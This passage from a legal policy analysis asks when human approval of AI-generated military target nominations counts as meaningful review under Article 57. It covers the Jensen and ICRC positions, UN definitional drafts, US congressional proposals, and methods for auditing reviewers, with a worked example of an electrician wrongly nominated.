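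Jensen relies partly on the lack of agreement among states. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN treaty under which governments discuss autonomous weapons, have not accepted that the law requires human involvement in selecting and engaging targets. He thinks their views vary too much to support a claim that a prohibition already exists. He also quotes the scholar Masahiro Kurosaki, who calls the human-centred approach "merely a product of the history" of the law.

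The wording of Article 57 gives this reading some support. It places the duty on "those who plan or decide upon an attack" but does not say that they must perform every step themselves. Sari cites William Boothby, a specialist in targeting law, who describes the provision as "agnostic" about whether a human or something else takes the precautions. Sari also cites the scholar Marco Sassòli, who accepts that the rules address humans but thinks planners can comply from a distance if they define the parameters of the attack and make sure the machine has the information to apply them.

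On Jensen's reading, an approval that only ratifies the machine's choice is not unlawful in itself. Because it adds nothing to the verification, the attack can be lawful only if the rest of the process provided enough verification.

The attacker still has to do everything feasible to verify targets. Suppose a system is right 98% of the time, so 20 of every 1,000 nominations are wrong, and reviewers could catch 12 of those errors with little delay by checking a second database. A reviewer who approves every nomination leaves those 12 people on the list, although a feasible check would have removed them. Sari writes more generally that, all other things being equal, the duty requires human involvement where people can verify targets with more confidence than a machine can.

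### Judgements that belong to people

The ICRC takes the opposite view. In a 2019 paper that Jensen quotes, it said that those who plan, decide on and carry out attacks must make "context-specific judgements", and that the design and use of both weapons and decision-support systems "must enable combatants to make these judgements". A screen that shows only a name and a score would not enable them to do so.

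According to Sari, the ICRC stated its position more fully in 2026. It accepts that machines may carry out technical tasks, but holds that decisions about whether an attack is lawful "cannot be delegated to machine processes". It reasons that the status of a person or object depends on context and values, which a formula or general target profile cannot capture.

Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti went further in a 2016 chapter, arguing that the law of armed conflict obliges attackers to exercise discretion, that automated systems cannot do so, and that autonomous weapons are therefore unlawful. Their argument concerns weapons, but it extends fairly easily to a reviewer who could exercise discretion but rubber-stamps the machine's choices instead. Similarly, in administrative law, an official who must decide each application on its merits but signs whatever the computer prints has not made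 the decisions, even if most of the printouts are right.

Bo argues that the person matters because compliance takes "contextual and evaluative judgements" as well as the recognition and classification of objects. She also quotes the legal scholar Taylor Kate Woodcock, who objects that asking whether military AI can comply better than humans wrongly equates an algorithm's output with human judgement. In the van driver's case, someone still has to decide whether delivering bread to a weapons store makes him a lawful target.

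If the ICRC is right, an approval that only ratifies the machine's choice is unlawful unless someone else has made the assessment, even when the target is genuine and the system is highly accurate. Better software would not make it lawful, because no person would have made a decision that the law assigns to people.

### Dividing the work between people and machines

Sari rejects the claim that legal assessments can never be delegated, but he does not think attackers may delegate them freely. He asks which of the four elements of verification a machine can perform to the standard the law requires of people. He argues that the ICRC's distinction between technical and legal tasks doesn't help much with this question, because a machine that matches sensor data to a stored profile at a set level of confidence is already doing part of what Article 57 requires.

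He uses the Harpy, a radar-seeking munition, as a simple case. People decide in advance that hostile air-defence radars are military objectives, build the library of signals and set the certainty required for a match. This leaves little to be judged when the munition detects a signal, because that signal is the feature that defines the category.

Sari's harder case is modelled on the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided munition that recognises targets from features it has learned. He imagines sending such a weapon to search an area for both mobile air defences and artillery. The weapon would have to use proxy features to classify what it found. If it could also adjust its own target profiles, it would begin to change the legal classification that people had given it rather than only apply it.

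A system that rates people as possible members of an armed group is closer to the SPICE-250 than to the Harpy. Telephone habits are probably weaker evidence of membership than a vehicle's shape is of its type. A reviewer who only ratifies the system's choices leaves it to determine who is a member, which is the most doubtful part of the work.

Sari's main objection to the ICRC is that it wants people to complete the legal assessments before they activate an autonomous weapon, when the weapon has not yet found a specific target for them to assess. Anyone who insists that only people may make these assessments must therefore conclude that all autonomous weapons are unlawful, as Lieblich and Benvenisti do but the ICRC does not.

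This is a serious problem for the ICRC's position on autonomous weapons, but it doesn't arise with decision-support systems, because the software identifies a particular person or building before anyone attacks. The reviewer has a specific target to assess, so requiring human assessment is workable, whether or not the law already requires it.

Another objection to delegation is that the Protocol's presumption of civilian status "in case of doubt" seems to require a mind capable of doubting. Sari replies that a system gives effect to the presumption if it holds fire whenever its confidence falls below a set level. This approach works only if the confidence figure reflects the real chance of a correct identification, and a score from 1 to 100 may not.

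Sari would allow a force to delegate all four elements, provided the system could verify targets to the required certainty and the military benefit of relying on it outweighed any likely humanitarian harm. But he reports near-universal agreement that current AI cannot make the contextual, value-based judgements that proportionality requires. A person would still have to weigh the danger to a man's family before a strike on his home, even if nobody needed to recheck his identity.

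### Do the critics idealise human judgement?

Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, complains that critics assert that compliance with the law always requires human judgement but never explain why. His essay closed a symposium in the online edition of the *Harvard National Security Journal*, in which Bo, Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic had criticised his earlier defence of autonomous weapons.

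According to Heller, the law mostly relies on simple distinctions, such as combatant or civilian and fighting or surrendering, which soldiers generally draw from what they can see. He argues that telling a pickup from a tank is the same task for a person and a machine, and that people are not very good at it. They are also subject to fear, fatigue and prejudice. He calls his opponents' confidence in human soldiers "anthropo-optimism" and says it rests on faith as much as the confidence in technology they accuse him of.

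Heller does not defend empty approvals. He would permit an autonomous weapon only where it complies with the law at least as well as human soldiers do, and he puts the burden of proving this on the state that wants to use it. He also says that Israel's reliance on Lavender and the Gospel gives significant cause for concern. Where people and machines work together, he wants people involved if the machine is untrustworthy but not if it is reliable, because they may wrongly overrule it. A reviewer who rubber-stamps is little use in either case, because an unreliable machine needs someone who will check its work, and approving a reliable machine's choices only causes delay.

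Heller's argument is persuasive for tanks and soldiers in uniform. It is weaker for a suspected fighter at home, who may show no visible sign of his status. Heller accepts that some decisions about whether a civilian is taking part in hostilities need human judgement, and gives the example of two boys playing with toy guns.

Bo questions whether the comparison is possible, since there are no good statistics on how often people make targeting errors. Heller answers that psychological experiments and records of soldiers' shooting accuracy provide some evidence. But neither shows how often intelligence analysts wrongly identify someone as a member of an armed group. If the state bears the burden of proof, as Heller says, it can't meet it for a system like Lavender without measuring its analysts' errors as well as the system's.

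Anna Rosalie Greipl, a researcher at the Geneva Academy, agrees with Heller that lawyers imagine a decision-maker who is perfectly rational and in control of the technology, but she draws a different lesson. In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), she argues that people and software shape each other's choices from the design stage onwards, so safeguards have to cover the whole life of a system and not just the final decision.

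Greipl describes software that identifies threats from the way people walk or behave. It may flag a disabled civilian because its training data lacked similar movements, and reviewers who share the assumptions built into it are likely to miss the mistake. She says that giving reviewers more time may help but is unlikely to be enough. Her example also shows that a mistaken approval is not necessarily a rubber stamp, since a reviewer can examine the case conscientiously and still make the same error as the software.

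### When the disagreement changes the result

The table compares the two readings of Article 57. "Reliable" here means that the system identifies targets with the certainty the law requires.

| Situation | If the law requires a sufficient analysis | If the law requires a human assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable system, empty approval | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| Reliable system, empty approval, although a feasible review would have caught more errors | Unlawful | Unlawful |
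| Reliable system, empty approval, where a real review would add almost nothing or cost too much | Lawful | Unlawful |
| An analyst properly assesses the target and a commander approves it on that basis | Lawful | Lawful |

The readings differ only when the system is reliable and a real review would not be worthwhile. A ship's defences against incoming missiles may already meet both conditions. The operator has seconds, a missile in flight is plainly a military objective, and there may be no civilians nearby. Even the ICRC's approach might allow this if people had assessed the type of target and the area beforehand.

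A list of suspected fighters is much harder to fit into that category. The force would need to know how often the system is wrong and show that an analyst with other sources could add little. Lavender's reported error rate of 10% doesn't establish either point, and it comes from a check that seems to have tested affiliation rather than membership of the military wing.

The disagreement will matter more as the software improves. On Jensen's reading, a brief approval that is unlawful today could become lawful once the system is good enough, without any change in the law, whereas on the ICRC's reading it would remain unlawful however accurate the system became. Investigators would also need different evidence after a strike. Under Jensen's reading they would look mainly at the system's test results and error rates, while under the ICRC's they would have to find out what a person saw and decided.

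Article 57 does not clearly settle whether an approval that only ratifies the machine's choice is unlawful in itself, and states have not agreed on an answer, so we cannot say that the law already prohibits every such approval. But such an approval is a strong sign that the force left out a feasible check, particularly when the target is a person whose status nobody can see.

### Nominal approval and the UN definition

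UN negotiators have treated nominal approval mainly as a problem of definition, because the special rules they are discussing would cover only autonomous weapons. Their June 2026 draft, as Sari quotes it, covers only systems that "identify, select, and engage a target" with no operator stepping in. The word "and" means the system must perform all three functions itself.

Supporters of a broader definition argue that this leaves a loophole. If "select" means giving final approval, a person who rubber-stamps the machine's proposals is performing one of the three functions, and the system falls outside the definition. Suppose that software lists suspected fighters and passes each name to an armed drone, which finds and attacks the person after an operator taps "accept". The system would be an autonomous weapon without the tap, but because of it the force can say that a human intervened, even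 if the operator has seen no evidence and has never refused a name.

The draft also excludes a system when the personnel involved in the attack determine "the specific target or group of targets". Whether someone who merely taps "accept" has determined a target is debatable. "Determine" suggests a real decision, but the passages Sari quotes set no minimum for what the person must know or examine. An earlier version, from March 2026, used "chooses", which leaves the same doubt.

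Some earlier wording would have left less room for this argument. In 2019 the experts referred to autonomy in the identification, selection "or" engagement of a target. A draft from August 2024 also covered systems that "support the accomplishment of these tasks", which might have included decision-support systems, but the chair's next text dropped the phrase. In May 2025 the chair shortened the wording to "select and engage", explaining that selecting a target included identifying it.

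By December 2025 "identify" was back, because some delegations regarded it as a separate phase of targeting. The version in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) was provisional, on the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". States that prefer a narrow definition worry that a broad one might restrict weapons they already use lawfully, such as homing missiles.

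Sari recommends returning to "select and engage", with "select" covering the whole process by which a force narrows down possible targets. If a person only signed at the end, the machine would then have done most of the selecting. This would make the loophole harder to use, but Sari would also keep the exclusion for targets that people determine, so states would still have to agree on how much a person must do to determine one.

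Other paragraphs of the June draft do require human judgement and control, though not constant direct control, and "assessment of legal obligations by a human". Sari finds the quoted phrase ambiguous. It may mean that a person must make the assessment, or only that a person must answer for it, so the draft doesn't settle the dispute between Jensen and the ICRC. Some delegations wanted firmer rules. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, one delegation at a January consultation called for a ban on systems that don't allow meaningful human control.

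Adding a nominal approver could take a system outside all of these provisions, and outside stricter ones that states might add later. In August 2026 the ICRC (2026) proposed that a binding treaty prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly. The drone in the example would fall under that ban if it attacked without approval. A force might avoid the ban by adding an approval button, although this would not make the people on the list any safer.

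A UN transcript records that the experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September. However, states did not open treaty negotiations at their review conference in November. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", and the conference agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status remains unsettled. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to both American and Russian opposition. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that the 128 countries involved will keep talking until 2028.

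No binding treaty rule currently depends on this definition of an autonomous weapon. The duty to verify applies whether or not a system meets it, so a nominal approval that kept a system outside the definition would not make the attack lawful.

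## What would make a review legally meaningful?

A review is legally meaningful if the reviewer could discover that a nomination is wrong and could then stop the attack. No treaty lists what such a review must contain. Human Rights Watch argues that the law presupposes a decision-maker with the training, information, time and procedures to exercise judgement. Most of the more detailed proposals explain what one of these four requirements involves.

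### What the reviewer should see

A reviewer has to know where evidence came from and how old it is to assess whether it is reliable. Andersin (2025) argues in *The Use of the 'Lavender' in Gaza and the Law of Targeting* that users should know which sources a system relied on, so that they can look for more information if needed. The reviewer should see the date of the latest observation, because a file edited last week may still describe a building as it was ten years ago.

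Human Rights Watch says a user may be unable to question an output because the model's reasoning is unreadable, the data that went into it is undisclosed, the details are classified or a trade secret, or the user lacks time, training or documentation. A force can fix most of these problems without making the model itself understandable. For example, a reviewer can find out that the telephone belongs to the man's brother without knowing how the software arrived at a score of 87. An explanation of the score would show which inference to test, but not whether the underlying records are accurate.

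Checking a source that the machine has not used helps with another part of the duty, gathering information, but only if the source bears on the point in doubt. Andersin, citing the targeting specialist William Boothby, suggests that a force that has facial recognition may even be obliged to use it to confirm a target's identity. But a match indicates only who the person probably is, not whether they belong to an armed group. Shadows and awkward angles make false matches likely in crowded places, and an Israeli official has said that the technology sometimes wrongly flagged civilians in Gaza as wanted militants. Facial recognition would also not be an independent source if the system had already used it to produce the nomination.

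### Reasons, refusals and training

Requiring reviewers to write down a target's legal category and the evidence for it helps with legal characterisation, because a file that shows only some link to Hamas will not support the claim that "he belongs to the military wing". Written reasons can become a formality if everyone pastes in the same sentence. A force should ask for reasons for approvals as well as rejections, since people tend to miss more errors when rejecting takes extra work.

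Giving reviewers the authority to refuse a target helps fulfil the duty to cancel or suspend an attack when the target turns out to be unlawful. Andersin warns of "action bias", a tendency to act even when the evidence is missing. One way to counter it is to let reviewers return a file with a question, instead of only approving or refusing it, and to ensure that no strike goes ahead merely because nobody answered in time.

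Andersin also wants enough staff and enough time to check each recommendation, but considers it unclear how much time the law requires. She cites an Israeli official who said in 2023, before the Gaza war, that work that once took hours now took minutes, "with a few more minutes for human review". Those few minutes are several times longer than the 20 seconds the officer B. described.

Limiting the number of files a reviewer handles in a shift protects the time available for each one. Wolf notes that long hours and fatigue can affect even a simple check, such as whether a target is male.

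Reviewer training is most useful when it covers how a particular system fails. Andersin writes that Lavender reportedly flagged people who had the same name as a known militant. A reviewer who knows this can compare dates of birth, but one who has heard only that the system is 90% accurate doesn't know what to check. Andersin also cites a 2021 assessment that found Israel lacked data to train its system on what is not a target. CSET's *AI for Military Decision-Making* adds that users need to understand what a system is for and whether its training data support its conclusions, because a flexible tool without clear limits is prone to misuse.

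### What the law already requires

The table separates what Article 57 already demands from the particular methods that people have proposed for meeting it.

| Proposal | Part of the duty it serves | Existing law or policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Access to evidence and its date | Assessing reliability | Someone must test the evidence; showing all of it to the final reviewer is policy |
| An independent source | Gathering information | Law where feasible, but no fixed number of sources |
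| Written reasons | Legal characterisation | Mostly policy |
| Authority to refuse | Cancelling or suspending an attack | Someone must have it; giving it to every reviewer is policy |
| Enough time | All four steps | Law where feasible, but no figure |
| Workload limits | All four steps | Policy |
| Training on failures | Mainly assessing reliability | No set level; Andersin finds that the law does not regulate technical knowledge |

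A policy measure can still be legally necessary in practice. For example, if reviewers assigned 400 files a day could not do the required checks, a workload limit would be necessary to comply with the law.

In a submission to the United Nations, the ICRC starts from existing law and asks where states may need "additional legal, policy or operational measures". The ICRC had already worked with Geneva researchers on a report about decision-support systems, drawing on two expert workshops. According to the Geneva Academy's *New Report on Artificial Intelligence and Related Technologies in Military Decision-Making* (2024), the report was meant to explore measures for both the design and use of these systems. Design matters because a reviewer can't open a source that the interface doesn't display.

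Other proposals would restrict the software. Human Rights Watch wants an immediate moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions until states can guarantee, among other things, that people can explain and trace its outputs. Andersin suggests that it may be necessary to limit such systems to certain tasks or restrict them where many civilians are present. A moratorium would be new policy, but the existing duty of precaution could require Andersin's restriction in a particular place if reviewers there had no feasible way of catching the system's mistakes.

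Dorsey and Bo conclude that regulators, armed forces and engineers should address decision-support systems as well as autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", but Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that it does not cover software that generates target recommendations. A reviewer of Maven's nominations therefore works outside the directive's main safeguards, although the law of war still applies.

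### The debate in Congress

On 16 September 2026, James McGovern and Chris Smith, co-chairs of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the US House of Representatives, hosted a commission hearing on military AI. The commission's notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses: Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA, Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch, and Joe Chapa, an ethics researcher at the University of Massachusetts Boston.

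Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a hearing said human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. This supports judging a review by its content rather than by whether a person was present. But no witness came from the Defense Department, so the hearing offered little evidence of how American reviewers work.

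Only the department can supply that information. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) sets out what members should ask department officials about AI in targeting and the protections against civilian harm. After the Iran campaign, some of the most useful facts would be how many machine nominations people reviewed, how many they rejected and why, and what the reviewers could see. An assurance that a human approved every strike would not provide these facts.

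A House subcommittee has also proposed controls on software for "target development" and "engagement recommendation", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. This wording would cover much of what Directive 3000.09 leaves out. A Senate panel approved its own rules on autonomous weapons and military AI, including a section telling the Pentagon to assess how AI affects the retention of essential skills. This matters for review because an analyst who can no longer assess a target without the software is poorly equipped to notice its mistakes. It is uncertain whether the Senate draft will pass, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. In *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) welcome the steps in Congress but find that important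 gaps remain.

A safeguard in a statute is harder to remove than one in an internal directive, which a new defence secretary can usually rewrite without anyone else's approval. In 2018, Congress required the Pentagon to create a centre to develop training and doctrine for reducing civilian casualties. A defence official told Air & Space Forces Magazine, for *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, that the second Trump administration sought to close the centre but needed Congress to repeal the requirement.

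### A minimum review time

The simplest rule to write into law would be a minimum time for human decisions. In *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation recommends that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the rule, and some defensive systems would be exempt.

ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* explains the proposed minimum time. Studies of drivers taking back control from automated cars suggest that people need at least about three seconds to build even minimal awareness of a situation, and that their understanding keeps improving until about seven. Research on telling friend from enemy in combat found that identification suffered when position updates were about ten seconds late. The proposed minimum lies between these figures. It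 would not apply to systems that intercept incoming rockets, and commanders could require longer where many civilians are present or the type of target is especially ambiguous.

This evidence concerns people watching a situation develop. Noticing a stopped car while driving is very different from finding out whether someone belongs to an armed group. The ten-second figure measures the harm of old data and is weak evidence of how long a person needs to think. ARI also cites the Patriot missile crew that shot down a British Tornado aircraft in 2003. The crew's operator had less than ten seconds, but ARI concedes that five seconds might not have prevented the mistake.

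A minimum review time is easy to audit because software can record when a recommendation appeared and when someone approved it. But the record shows only that time passed, and an operator can simply wait out the minimum and then click. A longer minimum would not solve this. Under a ten-minute rule, a reviewer could open ten files at once and approve them all ten minutes later, having spent an average of one minute on each.

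ARI's rule would also do little to improve the review of a list of suspected fighters. It sets a minimum time between a recommendation to engage and the attack, and B.'s 20-second checks lasted four times that minimum. A legal minimum long enough for a real investigation would stop crews from striking a launcher that is visibly preparing to fire. Waivers could solve that problem, but if a force needed them every day, the minimum would have little practical effect.

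### Review scaled to risk

Alternatively, the rule could require more checking where a mistake is more likely or would do more harm. It could specify what reviewers have to establish and let the review take as long as that requires. For a tank in the open, they might only have to confirm what it is and that it is still in use. For a suspected fighter at home, they would need recent evidence of his role from a source the machine had not used, and confirmation that he was the man in the house.

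Scaling the review to each target's risk fits Article 57 better than setting a fixed review time, because what is feasible depends on the circumstances. But someone has to decide how risky each target is, and a force in a hurry may put too many in the lowest-risk category. It may also scale the review by rank instead of risk, as Israeli forces reportedly did when they checked senior commanders far more carefully than junior members.

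Required checks and time limits can work together if a short review time triggers an inspection but doesn't determine whether the review was adequate. For example, a force could require certain checks for every person on a list and automatically send any approval that took under two minutes to another reviewer. That reviewer might find that the quick approval was sound because an analyst had already done the work.

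### How could a force tell whether reviews work?

Rejection rates are the easiest measure to collect, because the software already records each decision. A single rate means little, but comparing rates over time can be informative. If a force lowers its threshold for nominating targets, reviewers will see weaker cases and should reject a larger share. If the rate stays at 2%, they are probably not examining the evidence. A force should not set a target for rejections, because reviewers could meet it by rejecting names at random.

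Staff can measure the detection rate more directly by adding invented false targets to the nominations and counting how many the reviewers catch. Airport security uses a similar method, adding images of weapons to the X-rays of real luggage that screeners see. The test needs enough cases to give a precise estimate. If reviewers catch 15 of 20, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 51% to 91%. If they catch 75 of 100, the range narrows to roughly 65% to 83%.

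The test result also depends on which errors the staff think to plant. Reviewers who only listen for a male voice would catch every woman planted as a false target but miss every man planted who drives a bread van. The force must also ensure that no planted name can reach a crew, for example by using fictitious people and addresses and having the software remove them after the review.

In a blind second review, another person examines the same nominations without knowing what the first reviewer decided. Comparing their results can give an estimate of the errors that both missed. Suppose that one reviewer finds 30 errors in 1,000 nominations, the other finds 20, and 15 are the same. The second reviewer caught half of the errors that the first one found. If that reviewer also caught about half of all the errors, the total is:

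(30 × 20) ÷ 15 = 40

The two reviewers together found 35 different errors, so about five probably escaped both. This estimate is reliable only if the reviewers make their mistakes independently and someone confirms that each rejected nomination was wrong. If both read the same misleading file, they will tend to miss the same people, and the estimate will be too low. The test is better if the second reviewer uses other sources and cannot see the machine's score. That takes more resources, so a force would probably do it only for a random sample.

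Logs can record the system's version and threshold, the age of the evidence, the files the reviewer opened and the reasons for the decision. They provide stronger evidence that a check was skipped than that it was done, because they can show that a reviewer never opened a file but not that the reviewer read it. Andersin also stresses that investigators of possible war crimes need to be able to trace a recommendation to its origins.

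None of these methods replaces finding out afterwards whom a strike killed. Foreign Policy In Focus' *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* proposes that when there is credible evidence of grave civilian harm, the system should be temporarily suspended in comparable missions, the data and approval process should be independently reviewed, and the public should be given an explanation. The independent review might reveal a fault that every target reviewer had missed. But it would come too late for the first victims and would depend on evidence getting out of the area the force had bombed.

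### Cost, delay and missed targets

These safeguards have military drawbacks, because longer reviews take more staff time and extra checks lead reviewers to reject some real targets. A force can lose fewer of these targets by sending doubtful files back for more evidence, so that a fighter rejected in one review can return to the list later.

Senior officials also want speed from the software. *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (Lee, 2026) reports that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, named "targeting cycles" among the areas where AI gives an advantage. ARI itself accepts that a five-second delay would be a disadvantage if China or Russia had weapons that engaged at machine speed.

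The retired US Air Force general David Deptula objects more broadly. He doubts that a targeting system built for counter-insurgency would be much use in a war with an opponent such as China, which would be faster and larger in scale. The Pentagon's action plan on civilian harm, by contrast, describes its measures as suitable for both kinds of war. Like the American military lawyers' case for speed, Deptula's objection is strongest for targets that are moving or firing, and it hardly applies to a display that shows how old a photograph is.

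An intelligence service may also refuse to let dozens of reviewers see which informant named a suspect, because a leak could get the informant killed. Reviewers could still test the evidence if the service told them when the informant reported, whether the informant had direct knowledge, and whether another source agreed.

### An electrician, reviewed twice

Suppose software nominates a 41-year-old man as a member of an armed group's signals unit, with a score of 91. Over two months, his phone was located on nine nights at a building where the group runs a radio post, and was used for 40 calls with the unit's commander. The force plans to strike him at home tomorrow night.

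In a 20-second review, an officer sees a nominated target's name, photograph and score, and listens to part of a call. The voice is male and the photograph shows a man of about the right age, so the officer approves the target.

Another officer spends 90 minutes on the file, mostly waiting for a colleague to find the electricity company's repair log. The man turns out to be one of the company's electricians. The log records faults at the building on seven of the nine nights, and most of the calls were made shortly before those visits. The last visit was six weeks ago.

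| Question | What 20 seconds can establish | What 90 minutes can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Whose telephone is it? | Probably a man's | The electrician's, according to the company's contact list |
| How old is the evidence? | Nothing, unless the screen shows a date | The last visit was six weeks ago |
| Why was he at the radio post? | Nothing | Repairs on seven nights, with two unexplained |
| Does he belong to the group? | Only that the software rates him highly | The main evidence has an innocent explanation, and nothing else shows membership |
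| Is he the man in the house? | Nothing | Nothing yet; someone must identify him before any strike |
| Could an investigator check the decision? | Only that someone approved it, and when | Yes, from the sources and written reasons |

The longer review does not prove that he is a civilian, since he may have been repairing the group's radios or carrying messages for the commander on the other two nights. The officer therefore returns the file, asks an analyst to find out what happened on those nights, and records that the present evidence does not support a strike. If the analyst finds recent recordings of him passing the commander's orders to fighters, the officer will have a much stronger reason to approve the target.
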